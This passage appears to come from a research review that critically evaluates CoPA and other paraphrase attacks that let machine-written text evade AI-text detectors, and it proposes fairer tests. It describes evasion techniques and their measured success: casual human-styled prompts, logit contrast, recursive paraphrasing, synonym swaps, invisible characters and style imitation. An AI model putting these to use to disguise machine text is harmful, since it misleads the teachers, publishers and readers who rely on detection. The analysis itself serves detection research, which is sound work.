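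| CoPA with R1-Distill-32B | 24% | 43% |
| CoPA with GLM-4-9B | 31% | 87% |
| DIPPER | 76% | 75% |

When CoPA used GLM-4-9B, TOCSIN still flagged 87% of the rewrites, compared with 98% of the unaltered texts. DIPPER evaded TOCSIN better, both on these texts and on Wikipedia passages and long answers. Yet the same GLM rewrites did far better than DIPPER's against Fast-DetectGPT. Fang and colleagues do not explain the difference. GLM-4-9B is the smallest of the four models, but size cannot be the only factor, since QwQ-32B did better than a model more than twice as large. The researchers preferred Qwen2.5-72B because reasoning models like QwQ-32B, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering, took much longer.

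An outside test found no general advantage for CoPA over DIPPER. In *MASH*, Gu, Li and Hu (2026) compared their own attack with both methods, using 100 machine-written texts from each of six kinds of writing. Against a RoBERTa detector trained on the same kinds of writing, an average of 12% of CoPA's rewrites passed as human, compared with 29% of DIPPER's. Against Binoculars, the averages were 16% and 35%, and DIPPER did better on all six kinds.

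This result is hard to compare with the original one. Gu and colleagues ran CoPA on a model with 7 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B, and used milder settings for DIPPER. They also had an interest in showing that existing methods were weak. They reported that the perplexity of CoPA's rewrites was between 24 and 42 in the RoBERTa test but between 8 and 10 in the Binoculars test. CoPA uses neither detector, so the same rewrites should have had the same perplexity in both tests. The results still fit the GLM-4-9B finding that CoPA can lose its lead when a small model does the rewriting.

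Using a small model saves time and memory. Gu and colleagues found that CoPA took 6.7 seconds per text and about 15 gigabytes of graphics memory, while DIPPER took 58.6 seconds and about 22 gigabytes. Qwen2.5-72B would need much more memory than either. CoPA also needs no specially trained paraphraser, which Fang and colleagues count as an advantage. This matters mainly to someone building a new paraphraser, because Krishna and colleagues released DIPPER for anyone to download.

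### Rewriting more than once

Paraphrased text can be paraphrased again. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) called this recursive paraphrasing and tested up to five rounds. One of their main targets was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices. At a 1% false-positive rate, one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered detection of the watermark from 99.8% to 80.7%, and five rounds lowered it to below 20%.

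Fang and colleagues ran CoPA and DIPPER for up to five rounds each on news articles written by GPT-3.5, and tested the results with two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and TOCSIN. More rounds generally lowered the detection rate slightly. DIPPER's rewrites also lost meaning quickly, with fewer of them scoring above 0.76 on P-SP, a measure of similarity in meaning. Fang and colleagues conclude that repetition is of limited use and that one round of CoPA is already effective.

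The human raters in Sadasivan and colleagues' study saw a milder loss of meaning. After one round of paraphrasing, they gave 70% of DIPPER's rewrites one of the top two scores for preserving content. That share was 80% after four rounds and 61% after five. The two findings may be compatible, because a small drift in meaning can push many texts below a fixed cut-off at about the same time. Krishna and colleagues had also warned that repeated paraphrasing would take a text too far from its original meaning.

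*RADAR* (2023) reports even less benefit from repetition. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased machine-written news texts several times. Detectors other than RADAR did noticeably worse on the paraphrased texts, but further rounds did not generally make detection harder. A watermark should fade with each round because the rewriting replaces more of the words that carry it. A detector that looks for machine style is less likely to lose its signal, because a machine also writes each new version.

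## How much of the effect comes from the contrast, and how much from the prompt?

CoPA evaded detection far better than a plain paraphrasing request to the same model, Qwen2.5-72B. It uses a more specific prompt, which asks for a casual register, and also subtracts the machine-styled logits. Fang and colleagues' tests of the method's parts suggest that the prompt accounted for most of the improvement, at least against Fast-DetectGPT.

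### Switching the contrast off

Fang and colleagues tried contrast strengths from 0 to 1 on their first 50 news articles. A strength of 0 uses the human-styled prompt with no contrast. They measured how often Fast-DetectGPT flagged the rewrites at a 5% false-positive rate. It flagged fewer rewrites at every positive strength than at 0, and the fewest at 0.5.

They published these results only as a graph whose vertical axis runs from 10% to 22%, so the human-styled prompt alone must have brought detection down to about 22% or less. The table shows this next to the results for the full set of articles.

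| News articles, Fast-DetectGPT | Flagged | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered machine text | 95% | 150 |
| Qwen with the plain request | 85% | 150 |
| Qwen with the human-styled prompt, no contrast | about 22% at most | 50 |
| Qwen with CoPA (λ = 0.5) | 17% | 150 |

Rewording by Qwen lowers the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, and the more specific prompt lowers it by about another 60. On the 50 articles, the contrast could account for at most 12 points, or six texts.

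A rate of 20% measured on 50 texts has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true rate for the prompt alone could be higher than the graph shows. But even at 33%, the prompt and the rewording together would account for about four-fifths of the fall from 95% to 17%.

How much the contrast contributes is much less certain. Two independent samples of 50 rewrites would differ by six texts or more about one time in ten by chance. Every positive strength did better than zero, which is some evidence for the contrast, but all were compared with the same baseline, so an unlucky batch of rewrites at zero would make every other setting look good. Picking the best of several strengths on the same few articles also tends to exaggerate the benefit.

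A small difference in percentage points could still matter to someone trying to evade the detector. If the true detection rates were 22% with the prompt alone and 10% with the contrast added, the contrast would prevent more than half of the detections that remained. Fang and colleagues report this test only for Fast-DetectGPT, so the contrast's share of the effect could differ for other detectors.

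In the same paper's examples, however, three rewrites made with the human-styled prompt alone received machine likelihoods of 0.99, 0.72 and 0.98 from Fast-DetectGPT. CoPA's versions of the same articles, which also used the contrast, scored 0.05, 0.11 and 0.25. Fang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is unstable and that the contrast makes evasion more reliable.

These examples are compatible with the graph. If the prompt alone fails on a fifth of the 150 articles, there are about 30 failures to choose examples from. Each rewrite is also randomly sampled, so an article whose first rewrite got a high detection score would probably get a lower one on a second attempt with the same prompt. A fair test would compare CoPA's version with that second attempt.

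### Other human-styled prompts

Fang and colleagues also ran CoPA with two other human-styled prompts. One asks for a general human style with varied sentences and less common synonyms, and the other asks for the same in an academic register. The table gives the detection rates on news articles at a 5% false-positive rate, with the plain request for comparison.

| | Fast-DetectGPT | TOCSIN | RoBERTa | R-Detect |
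|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no contrast | 85% | 91% | 55% | 69% |
| General prompt with contrast | 25% | 43% | 15% | 19% |
| Academic prompt with contrast | 24% | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| Casual prompt with contrast | 17% | 27% | 23% | 5% |

The casual prompt did best against three of the four detectors, but the academic one did best against RoBERTa, so a casual register is not essential. The choice of prompt changed TOCSIN's rate by up to 17 points, which is more than the contrast could have changed Fast-DetectGPT's rate in the 50-article test.

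The same table contains the best evidence that the contrast may matter. The general prompt and the plain request both ask for human style, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged 60 points fewer of the rewrites made with the general prompt and the contrast. There are no results for the general prompt without the contrast. The contrast accounts for most of the 60 points if the general prompt alone would have done about as badly as the plain request, but it again adds little if the extra instructions about sentences and synonyms made the difference.

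The contrast may matter a great deal with a weak prompt and very little with a strong one. If so, no single percentage would describe its share of the effect.

### Other machine-styled prompts and the cut-off

Fang and colleagues compared four prompts for the machine-styled side: one to copy the passage, one to rewrite it in the tone of an AI assistant, and two that simply ask for a paraphrase or a rewrite. They used Fast-DetectGPT to score how machine-like each prompt's output was, and measured how often the detector flagged CoPA's rewrites when that prompt supplied the distribution to subtract. They report that CoPA worked better with prompts whose output was more machine-like.

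The detection rates in this graph lie between 16% and 25%, so the choice among the four prompts changed the rate by at most nine points. Without any contrast, the rate was at most 22%, which is below the top of that range. The two tests may have used different numbers of articles, but if they are comparable, subtracting the least suitable prompt may have achieved nothing.

Removing the cut-off, which excludes extremely unlikely words, had a small effect. Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 17.0% to 19.7% (four more texts out of 150), TOCSIN's from 26.7% to 31.3% (seven more) and R-Detect's from 4.7% to 5.3% (one more). One fewer rewrite kept the original meaning.

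The direction of the change is surprising, because allowing more unlikely words should make the text harder for Fast-DetectGPT and TOCSIN to detect. The change is probably due to chance differences between the two sets of rewrites. If so, repeating a run on 150 articles can change the result by several texts, which is another reason to be cautious about a gap of six texts or fewer among 50.

### A penalty on copying

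As the "Newbury" example showed, subtracting the copying prompt's predictions makes the rewrite less likely to reuse the passage's words. The formula shows when this would account for the whole effect.

Suppose the copying prompt gives almost all the probability to the next word of the original, and divides the remainder among the other words in the same proportions as the human-styled prompt does. The ratio of the two probabilities is then identical for every word except the original one. The contrast leaves the other words' chances relative to each other unchanged, and alters only the odds of the original word:

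new odds = (odds under the human-styled prompt)^(1 + λ) / (odds under the copying prompt)^λ.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the original word has a probability of 60% under the human-styled prompt and 99% under the copying prompt, the odds are 1.5 and 99. At λ = 0.5, the new odds are about 0.18, which is a probability of 16%. The subtraction here depends only on which word the original used, so it carries no information about machine style.

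A real copying prompt will not divide the remainder in exactly these proportions. For example, it may give relatively more to words that Qwen habitually uses, and the contrast would then make those words less likely too. Information about style could also come from places where the rewrite departs from the order of the original and the copying prompt has no obvious next word. Nobody has measured how much these cases contribute.

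The three printed examples fit the copying explanation, though they are weak evidence because they are few and were selected. The original article about Larry, the Downing Street cat, begins with "The furry feline". The version from the human-styled prompt alone keeps that opening, while CoPA's begins with "Larry, the PM's cat". In the other two examples, the prompt-only version also starts with the same word as the original, and CoPA's starts with a different one. If the prompt leads to copying, the next word should be most predictable at the start of the text, so a penalty on copying should be especially strong there.

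Rewording a text is not enough to make it look human. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged most of DIPPER's rewrites. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for paraphrase attacks, reports that repeated machine paraphrasing shifts a text's meaning but preserves the patterns of machine generation. If CoPA's penalty on copying helps, it probably does so by repeatedly steering Qwen away from words it would otherwise choose, which makes the text less predictable.

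There may also be an indirect effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that making a passage less like its machine-written original helps because a model's next words depend on the style of the text around them. An early change could therefore influence everything that follows.

One result favours Fang and colleagues' explanation. They report that asking for an assistant's tone made the machine-styled output easier to detect than an ordinary paraphrase, and that subtracting that output improved CoPA's results. This prompt asks for a style, not copying. But a rewrite in an assistant's tone may also keep more of a machine-written passage than an ordinary paraphrase does, so the comparison does not fully separate the two explanations.

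### Prompting alone in other studies

A human-styled prompt that cuts detection from 95% to about 20% is unusually successful compared with the results of several other studies. In *Detecting the Machine*, light rewriting by a small Qwen model raised AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of detector and text collection. The exception, which is missing from the paper's written summary, was DistilBERT on one collection, where AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951.

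A second, heavier round of rewriting lowered AUROC below its original level in eight of the ten combinations, but usually not by much. RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.962 on one collection. DistilBERT's fell the most, from 0.990 to 0.857 on the same collection, and the share of machine texts it flagged fell from 99.5% to 67.5%. The rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the model in CoPA's main experiments, so it may have been too small to follow such instructions well.

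Larger models are not always better at evading detection. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) tested text that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had revised after criticising its own draft for not seeming human enough. Detectors trained on such text classified it with 95% to 100% accuracy. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), text paraphrased with a direct prompt evaded MAGE, a trained detector, in only 3% of cases.

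In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 imitate the surface style of human passages, including their vocabulary and imperfections. The resulting texts fooled a baseline detector 70% of the time, but they fooled two detectors retrained on machine text from earlier evasion attempts only 0% and 0.6% of the time. Their explanation is that imitation changes the surface of a text but leaves the model's underlying token probabilities much as they were.

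This resembles the argument for CoPA that a prompt works only indirectly and that changing the probabilities directly should work better. However, the retrained detectors take only the finished text as input, so the explanation is inferred from their classifications. A prompt also changes the next-token distribution, and CoPA's contrast depends on that change.

Other studies show that a prompt alone can make AI text harder to detect. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, had an AI agent refine a rewriting prompt using a detector's verdicts as feedback, which makes the task easier. On scientific abstracts, Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% with an ordinary prompt to 27% with the refined one, with no change to the logits. Fang and colleagues did not search this way, but they chose the casual prompt partly because it made the attack more effective in their experiments.

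The register a prompt asks for also seems to affect detection. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) gave Gemini writing samples from 55 named authors and had it rewrite 991 AI-generated answers in their styles. The median score from QuillBot's AI detector fell from 100% to 0%, and the mean from 67.9% to 11.2%. Every rewrite scored 0% for ten of the authors, but the mean stayed above 50% for six others.

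The writers whose style remained detectable mostly write explanatory prose about science, policy or ideas, while those with the lowest scores more often write personal or conversational prose. Ameen and colleagues suggest that the detector may score measured explanatory prose as machine-like regardless of who wrote it, but they have not tested this. If other detectors do the same, a casual prompt could lower their scores without making the text more like what a person would write on the subject.

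Their study has a gap similar to CoPA's. They did not test a general request to sound human, so they cannot say how much the author's sample added to the effect of rewriting alone. The samples also gave the model human phrases to reuse, and the rewrites were about four times as long as the originals. Reused phrases don't fully explain the result, because rewrites that shared less than 5% of their five-word sequences with the sample still averaged only 15.2%.

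In these studies, whether prompting alone is enough to evade detection depends on the wording of the prompt, the model and the detector. The prompt's share of CoPA's effect, relative to the contrast's, may therefore change with a different prompt, model or detector.

### Would any disturbance do?

CoPA may also lower detection just by disturbing the model's usual probabilities, whatever the direction. *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of attacks, tested detectors mainly on text from GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters. Statistical detectors kept 91% of their original AUROC on average when the attack changed only the prompt, but 33% when it disturbed the text during generation. Trained detectors kept 98% and 92%, respectively.

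The study of sampling settings by Dubois and colleagues shows that a change with no human target can make AI text harder to detect without turning it into nonsense. One mild setting brought Llama's text close to the human samples in both vocabulary variety (an MTLD of 93, against 95) and perplexity (17, against 14). With that setting, AUROC was 0.77 for Binoculars and 0.78 for Fast-DetectGPT, while both exceeded 0.9 on more predictable text.

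The size of a change to the model's next-token distribution is a poor predictor of how detectable the text is. Dubois and colleagues measured this change as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability between each setting's distribution and the model's own. It had almost no correlation with AUROC (−0.06 for Binoculars and 0.05 for Fast-DetectGPT). For example, settings that restrict the model to its few most likely words change the distribution a great deal but make the text very easy to detect.

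Predictability mattered far more, as the earlier correlations with entropy showed. Both detectors in this study compared two models' predictions of what should come next and treated large differences as a sign of human writing. Unusual wording makes such differences more likely, even if no person would have written it.

A disturbance can also help a detector. Shill and Nandi found that replacing letters with look-alike characters raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 0.23 when the scoring model was GPT-2, but lowered it by 0.30 when it was GPT-Neo. Fang and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT with a version of GPT-2 as the scoring model, so their results for that detector might change with a different one.

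*EASE* (Zhou, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with CoPA. It changed a model's logits by a fixed formula that contains no information about human or machine style, and also raised the temperature. Both changes were larger where the model's next-word prediction was more certain. With Qwen3-8B continuing Wikipedia passages, the average detection rate of five detectors at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 65.5% to 33.9%. Average AUROC fell less, from 0.95 to 0.88.

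The change in the logits had an effect even without the higher temperature, when the average detection rate was 48.7%. The disturbance also worked against a trained detector, the larger of two RoBERTa classifiers, which flagged 53.5% of the ordinary output and 25% of the disturbed output. The paraphrasing methods that Zhou and colleagues used as baselines raised that classifier's detection rate to between 58% and 62%.

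The disturbed text was less predictable to the model that wrote it, with perplexity rising from 4.2 to 7.8, a factor of about 1.8. Its overlap with reference texts changed little, but Zhou and colleagues did not ask people to rate its quality. CoPA's news rewrites also had about 1.8 times the perplexity of the machine-written originals. The two studies measured perplexity on different texts with different models, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, an arbitrary disturbance can raise perplexity by as much as CoPA did.

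CoPA's own results also suggest that unpredictability matters. Fang and colleagues found that raising the temperature made the rewrites harder to detect, and that restricting the choice of words made them easier to detect. The graphs of these results run from about 10% to 30%, so ordinary sampling settings may have made at least as much difference as the contrast did.

There is also some evidence that CoPA does more than disturb the text. In a pilot test by Zhou and colleagues, adding stronger random noise to the logits generally lowered AUROC further. With CoPA, detection was lowest at a moderate contrast strength and rose again beyond it. Disturbance alone should not cause this rise, but a contrast that pushes the text past human style could. However, the rise amounts to a few texts out of 50, and a strong contrast may also make the text more predictable by concentrating the probabilities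 on fewer words.

CoPA's high fluency ratings also distinguish its text from the nonsense that models produce at high sampling temperatures. The ratings are evidence that Qwen and its prompts keep the text readable, but the text might also stay readable under a mild disturbance. There are no fluency ratings for text generated from the prompt without the contrast.

### An experiment that would isolate the contrast

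The simplest experiment would test two human-styled prompts, the plain request and the casual one, each with and without the contrast, and keep everything else the same, including the articles, the rewriting model and the sampling settings. Existing results for Fast-DetectGPT cover three of the four combinations, although one result comes from only 50 articles. The missing combination, the plain request with the contrast, would show whether the contrast can make up for a weak prompt.

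Two further versions would help explain any benefit. One would lower the probability of the original's next word as much as CoPA does, without changing the relative probabilities of the other words. If it worked as well as CoPA, a penalty on copying would be enough to explain the result. The other would add random changes to the human-styled logits, adjusted until the rewrites matched CoPA's average perplexity. If CoPA still did better than both, that would be good evidence that subtracting machine style has an effect of its own.

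The experiment would need several detectors, including some that weren't used to choose the prompts, and ratings of meaning and fluency for every version. It would also need many more texts, because with independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% requires about 900 rewrites per version. Using the same articles for every version and rewriting each one several times would reduce the number of articles needed.

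## How fair are the comparisons with paraphrase baselines?

CoPA beat DIPPER by a large margin in tests by Fang and colleagues, but DIPPER dates from 2023 and the researchers altered only the machine texts. They also used detectors built around older models and a similarity score that can miss factual errors.

### An ageing paraphraser

On texts from the RAID benchmark, Shill and Nandi found that DIPPER raised AUROC for five of nine detectors but lowered the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate for all nine. The table shows six of the nine.

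| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, after DIPPER | Flagged, unaltered | Flagged, after DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.94 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.83 | 0.91 | 69% | 59% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 0.76 | 0.91 | 58% | 53% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.81 | 23% | 19% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 24% | 21% |
| Average log-probability | 0.75 | 0.69 | 21% | 6% |

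The detection rate can fall while AUROC rises because the detection rate counts only the machine texts above the threshold, while AUROC depends on all of them. Before paraphrasing, 74% of the machine texts were above Binoculars' threshold, so they outscored practically every human text. For the AUROC to be 0.85, the other 26% must have outscored only about 45% of human texts on average, which is slightly worse than guessing. After DIPPER, only 68% were above the threshold, but the remaining 32% outscored about 80% of human texts. DIPPER made some high-scoring machine texts look less machine-like, but it also made some low-scoring ones look more so, and this second effect was large enough to raise AUROC.

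RAID contains many machine texts that are hard to detect because its source models include old base models. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.00 on ChatGPT's text but only 0.43 on text from the base model MPT. DIPPER's paraphrasing adds its own style to both kinds of text.

On DetectRL, a second collection, DIPPER raised AUROC for all nine detectors. The detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose for five, fell for three and stayed the same for one. Many of these texts would have been harder to detect without paraphrasing.

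A large lead over DIPPER can exaggerate what a method achieves, because DIPPER sometimes makes text easier to detect. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 12% of GPT-4o's news articles before rewriting, 42% after DIPPER and 6% after CoPA. CoPA therefore led DIPPER by 36 percentage points but lowered detection by only 6. The lead over DIPPER is more informative for GPT-3.5's articles, because Fast-DetectGPT flagged nearly all of them before rewriting.

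Shill and Nandi conclude only that paraphrasing not designed for evasion has stopped working, not that all rewording has. In their tests, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate to 30%, compared with 68% after DIPPER.

Simply asking a model to rephrase a text is also a weak baseline with some models. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan et al., 2025) found that ordinary paraphrasing raised the detection rates of RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT at a 1% false positive rate. Newer models may do better. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that paraphrasing by GPT-5 lowered every tested detector's AUROC by more than 10 points. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* adds a test set made with GPT-5.1 to its DIPPER paraphrases.

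Fang and colleagues gave the plain request to the same model they used for CoPA, which is the right way to compare the two methods. But people may be choosing between CoPA on an open model and a plain request to a stronger closed model whose logits aren't available. No published test compares those two options.

Fang and colleagues also tuned CoPA more than the baselines. They tried several prompts and contrast strengths for CoPA, partly by running Fast-DetectGPT on the news articles, but tested only one version of the plain request and one setting of DIPPER. The extra tuning cannot explain CoPA's whole lead, because CoPA did about as well on Wikipedia passages and long answers, and also did well against TOCSIN.

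### Altering the human text too

Most evasion tests alter only the machine texts and compare them with unaltered human ones, which Shill and Nandi call one-sided. If the alteration leaves its own traces, a detector may pick up those traces and seem to have become better at recognising machine text. Their two-sided test alters the human texts in the same way and compares the two altered groups.

Their clearest example uses invisible characters, which change the tokens a detector reads but not how the text looks. Adding these characters to machine texts raised the AUROC of average log-probability from 0.75 to nearly 1. When the human texts contained them too, AUROC was only 0.58. A threshold that flagged 1% of the original human texts flagged 98% of those with the characters added, so the detector was mostly reacting to the characters.

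Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration across the two collections. AUROC rose in 39 of them in the one-sided test, but the two-sided test showed no significant gain in any. Most of DIPPER's apparent help to detectors on RAID also disappeared:

| After DIPPER | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Rewritten human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
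| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.91 | 0.73 | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 0.91 | 0.74 | 15% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.81 | 0.65 | 7% |
| RADAR | 0.86 | 0.79 | 3% |

The last column uses thresholds that flag 1% of unaltered human texts. Shill and Nandi count every flag in this column as a false accusation. That is clearly right for invisible characters, since the person still wrote every word. It is less clear for DIPPER, because much of the final wording comes from a model, and a university that forbids AI rewriting might want it flagged. A two-sided test of paraphrasing therefore measures whether a detector can still identify the source of the content.

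Nobody seems to have published a test in which CoPA rewrites both human and machine articles. If detectors gave the two groups similar scores, that would suggest CoPA removes the evidence of origin they rely on. If the machine articles still scored higher, some of that evidence would have survived, even if both groups fell below the detection threshold.

Some newer benchmarks have part of what such a test needs. *PADBen* includes human text that a language model has paraphrased. *Triospect* (2026) introduces a collection of 16,000 texts, including machine texts humanized by human editors, by commercial tools or by simulation. But its test of humanized text compares that text with human texts that nobody has rewritten.

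### The missing informal human text

For news articles and Wikipedia passages, the detectors' thresholds come from formal human prose, while CoPA's rewrites are casual. If a detector gives informal writing lower scores regardless of who wrote it, CoPA's texts could pass as human because they are informal.

As an invented example, suppose a detector gives human news articles an average score of 0, casual human messages −1.5 and CoPA's rewrites 0.7, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging texts that score above 1.64 would catch 5% of the news articles and 17% of the rewrites. Flagging 5% of the casual messages would require a threshold of 0.14, which would catch 71% of the same rewrites. A rewrite can therefore look human when compared with news articles but machine-made when compared with casual messages.

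In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) show how much the kind of writing can affect detection. They tested a RoBERTa classifier on five kinds of text, including Reddit posts and research abstracts. Within each kind, it separated human and machine texts perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But at its default threshold of 0.5, it labelled 76.3% of the human abstracts as machine-made. In a map of the classifier's internal representations, formal human texts fell among the machine texts, while casual Reddit posts lay apart from them. The study covers only one detector, and most of the machine text came from Bloomz, an old model.

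Other evidence suggests that informality does not fully explain CoPA's results. When Creanga and Dinu had a small model write explanations for a five-year-old, the classifier still flagged 98.8% of them, so simple language is not always enough to avoid detection. CoPA's academic prompt asks for formal writing, yet it also did far better than the plain request.

The long answers provide a partial control, because the human texts in that collection are Reddit explanations. CoPA should have done worse there if formal thresholds were the main reason for its success, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 11% of CoPA's long answers, compared with 17% of its news rewrites. Reddit explanations still differ from casual retellings of a news story, so a full control would need people to write such retellings.

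### Facts that a similarity score misses

P-SP, the similarity score in CoPA's tests, can miss a single wrong detail. Wang and colleagues checked individual details in the output of other rewriting tools. Their program lists the numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted passages of at least three words in a source text, then searches the rewrite for each one.

They applied it to 11 commercial humanizers from the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard. Of the 33 AI-written source texts, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those texts.

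Quoted passages account for part of this result. No tool kept more than four of the 15 passages word for word, but only six of them were statements by named people. The others included sample phrases for asking for a promotion and questions an author might ask, and rewording these does not necessarily make a text false. The tools changed numbers or names in 11% to 58% of the texts that contained any, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least 20%. With about 20 texts per tool, the ranking of the tools is very uncertain.

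The program also makes mistakes. AI systems, not people, checked its accuracy, and the second audit confirmed 26 of the 31 changes it had flagged. It can miss real errors, as it did when one humanizer turned "rest 2–3 days before the event" into "take it easy the day before". The program found no change because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

Evading detection does not seem to require losing facts. Wang and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how well the tools evaded detectors and how many details they kept. An open humanizer preserved at least 97% of the numbers and names in US federal prose, although it reworded at least two-thirds of the quoted passages.

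Nobody has published such a check for CoPA, but the examples in its paper suggest one would be useful. In one article, a council leader calls a plan "great news for the town and the wider East Riding area". Paraphrasing with only the human-styled prompt kept the whole quotation, while CoPA kept only "great news" in quotation marks and dropped "East Riding". In another example, both versions turned a direct quotation into a paraphrase. Neither change makes the story false, but Wang and colleagues' program would count both as alterations. CoPA's 94% pass rate on P-SP for news does not measure how often a name, number or quotation changed.

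### Older detectors and small samples

Fang and colleagues ran DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. In Shill and Nandi's tests, Fast-DetectGPT detected fewer unaltered machine texts with GPT-2 XL than with GPT-Neo.

A somewhat newer scoring model does not necessarily solve this problem. Even when they used Falcon-7B, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than chance on the AI-styled rewrites that Wang and colleagues made with 2026 models, before any humanizing. Removing line breaks lowered the AUROC from 0.37 to 0.31 for Binoculars and from 0.39 to 0.30 for Fast-DetectGPT. If detectors could not recognise the text before humanizing, low detection rates afterwards would be weak evidence that the humanizer works.

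Wang and colleagues used 92 passages of federal prose for their full comparison, each with a human original, an AI-styled rewrite and humanized versions of that rewrite. All versions of a passage covered the same content, so detectors could not use differences in topic to tell them apart. The table shows how well five detectors distinguished the humanized texts from the human originals.

| Humanized federal prose | AUROC | Flagged at 5% false positives |
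|---|---|---|
| Jev, a general-purpose decision model | 0.864 | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.688 | 20% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.661 | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.654 | 8% |
| RADAR | 0.650 | 5% |

Jev flagged more than half of these texts, which might seem nearly undetectable to a researcher who used only Binoculars and RADAR. But at its default threshold, Jev also called 24% of the human originals AI. Its advantage may also be specific to this kind of text, since it did slightly worse than Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT in a pilot with 30 texts, including output from commercial humanizers.

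CoPA was tested against eight detectors, none of them commercial, although Xu and colleagues found that commercial detectors respond strongly to the assistant style that CoPA tries to remove. Results for other humanizers give little idea of how CoPA would do against commercial detectors, because they vary widely. On the leaderboard, seven commercial detectors gave humanized texts an average human probability between 0.13 and 0.96, depending on the humanizer.

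CoPA's samples are large enough for the main comparison with DIPPER, but the absolute detection rates are less certain than reporting them to two decimal places implies. Each collection supplied 150 texts. If each threshold also came from 150 human texts, the seven or eight highest-scoring texts would determine the 5% threshold. The true false-positive rate on new human texts of the same kind could then be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. The 1% threshold would depend on one or two texts, and the true rate could be between 0.2% and 4%. The same threshold applied to both methods, so this uncertainty does not make the comparison unfair to DIPPER.

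### The outside test of CoPA

Researchers who test new evasion methods still tend to compare them with DIPPER rather than CoPA. Only one later study, by Gu and colleagues, appears to have run CoPA, and in it DIPPER evaded both detectors, RoBERTa and Binoculars, more often on average. In each of the six kinds of writing, at most 20% of CoPA's rewrites passed the RoBERTa detector, and no news rewrites did. Between 5% and 25% passed Binoculars.

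Gu and colleagues used a much smaller rewriting model than Fang and colleagues did, and a different RoBERTa detector. Gu and colleagues trained their detector on the kinds of writing it had to judge, while Fang and colleagues used OpenAI's older classifier. Gu and colleagues also used a cut-off of 0.5 on their detector's score instead of a fixed false-positive rate.

CoPA's rewrites differed in quality as well as perplexity between Gu and colleagues' two tests. On an automatic measure of linguistic quality, they scored 0.63 to 0.69 in the RoBERTa test but only 0.25 to 0.45 in the Binoculars test, while DIPPER's quality was similar in both. The two tests probably used different settings or separate runs, and something may have gone wrong in the second. For example, the rewrites may have been repetitive, which would fit their low quality and low perplexity.

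In both papers, the researchers' own method ranked first. People usually know their own method best and spend more time making it work, so the comparisons may favor it even if neither team meant to be unfair. An independent team could reduce this problem by tuning every method equally.

### A fairer test

A fairer comparison would start with machine texts from several current models and human texts of similar length on the same subjects. It would score five groups:

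| Text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Machine articles, unaltered | Check that each detector can recognise them at all |
| Machine articles after each rewriting method | Measure evasion |
| Human articles, unaltered | Set the threshold for formal writing |
| Human articles after the same rewriting methods | Test whether evidence of origin survives |
| Casual retellings written by people | Set the threshold for informal writing |

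The retellings are the hardest part, because the researchers would have to make sure nobody used AI to write them. They are also the most useful comparison for CoPA's casual prompt, since they have the same content and register as its rewrites.

The rewriting methods would include CoPA, CoPA's human-styled prompt without the contrast, and a plain request to the same model. A plain request to a leading closed model would show whether CoPA improves on what people can already do easily. DIPPER would still be useful for comparison with older studies. The researchers would tune every method on one half of the texts and test it on the other, as the development and test sets in *Triospect* allow.

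Each kind of writing would have its own threshold, set using separate human texts. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 human texts, ten times the size of each of CoPA's collections. The detectors would include commercial services, recent trained classifiers and statistical detectors with newer scoring models, and some of them should not be used in tuning. The results would be reported separately for each source model, text length and type of detector, with margins of error, as Shill and Nandi recommend.

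The main result should be the share of rewrites that both evade a detector and keep the facts. Separate averages cannot give this share. If 83% of rewrites evade detection and 60% keep every fact, the share that does both could be anywhere between 43% and 60%. An automatic check could find missing numbers and names, but people would still need to read a sample for errors such as the changed advice about resting before an event.

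## Can detectors learn to catch the rewritten text?

Training on CoPA's rewrites makes a detector much better at recognising them. Fang and colleagues showed this by further training OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier on 5,000 human texts and 5,000 machine texts, including some CoPA rewrites, and testing it on news articles by GPT-3.5 at a 5% false-positive rate.

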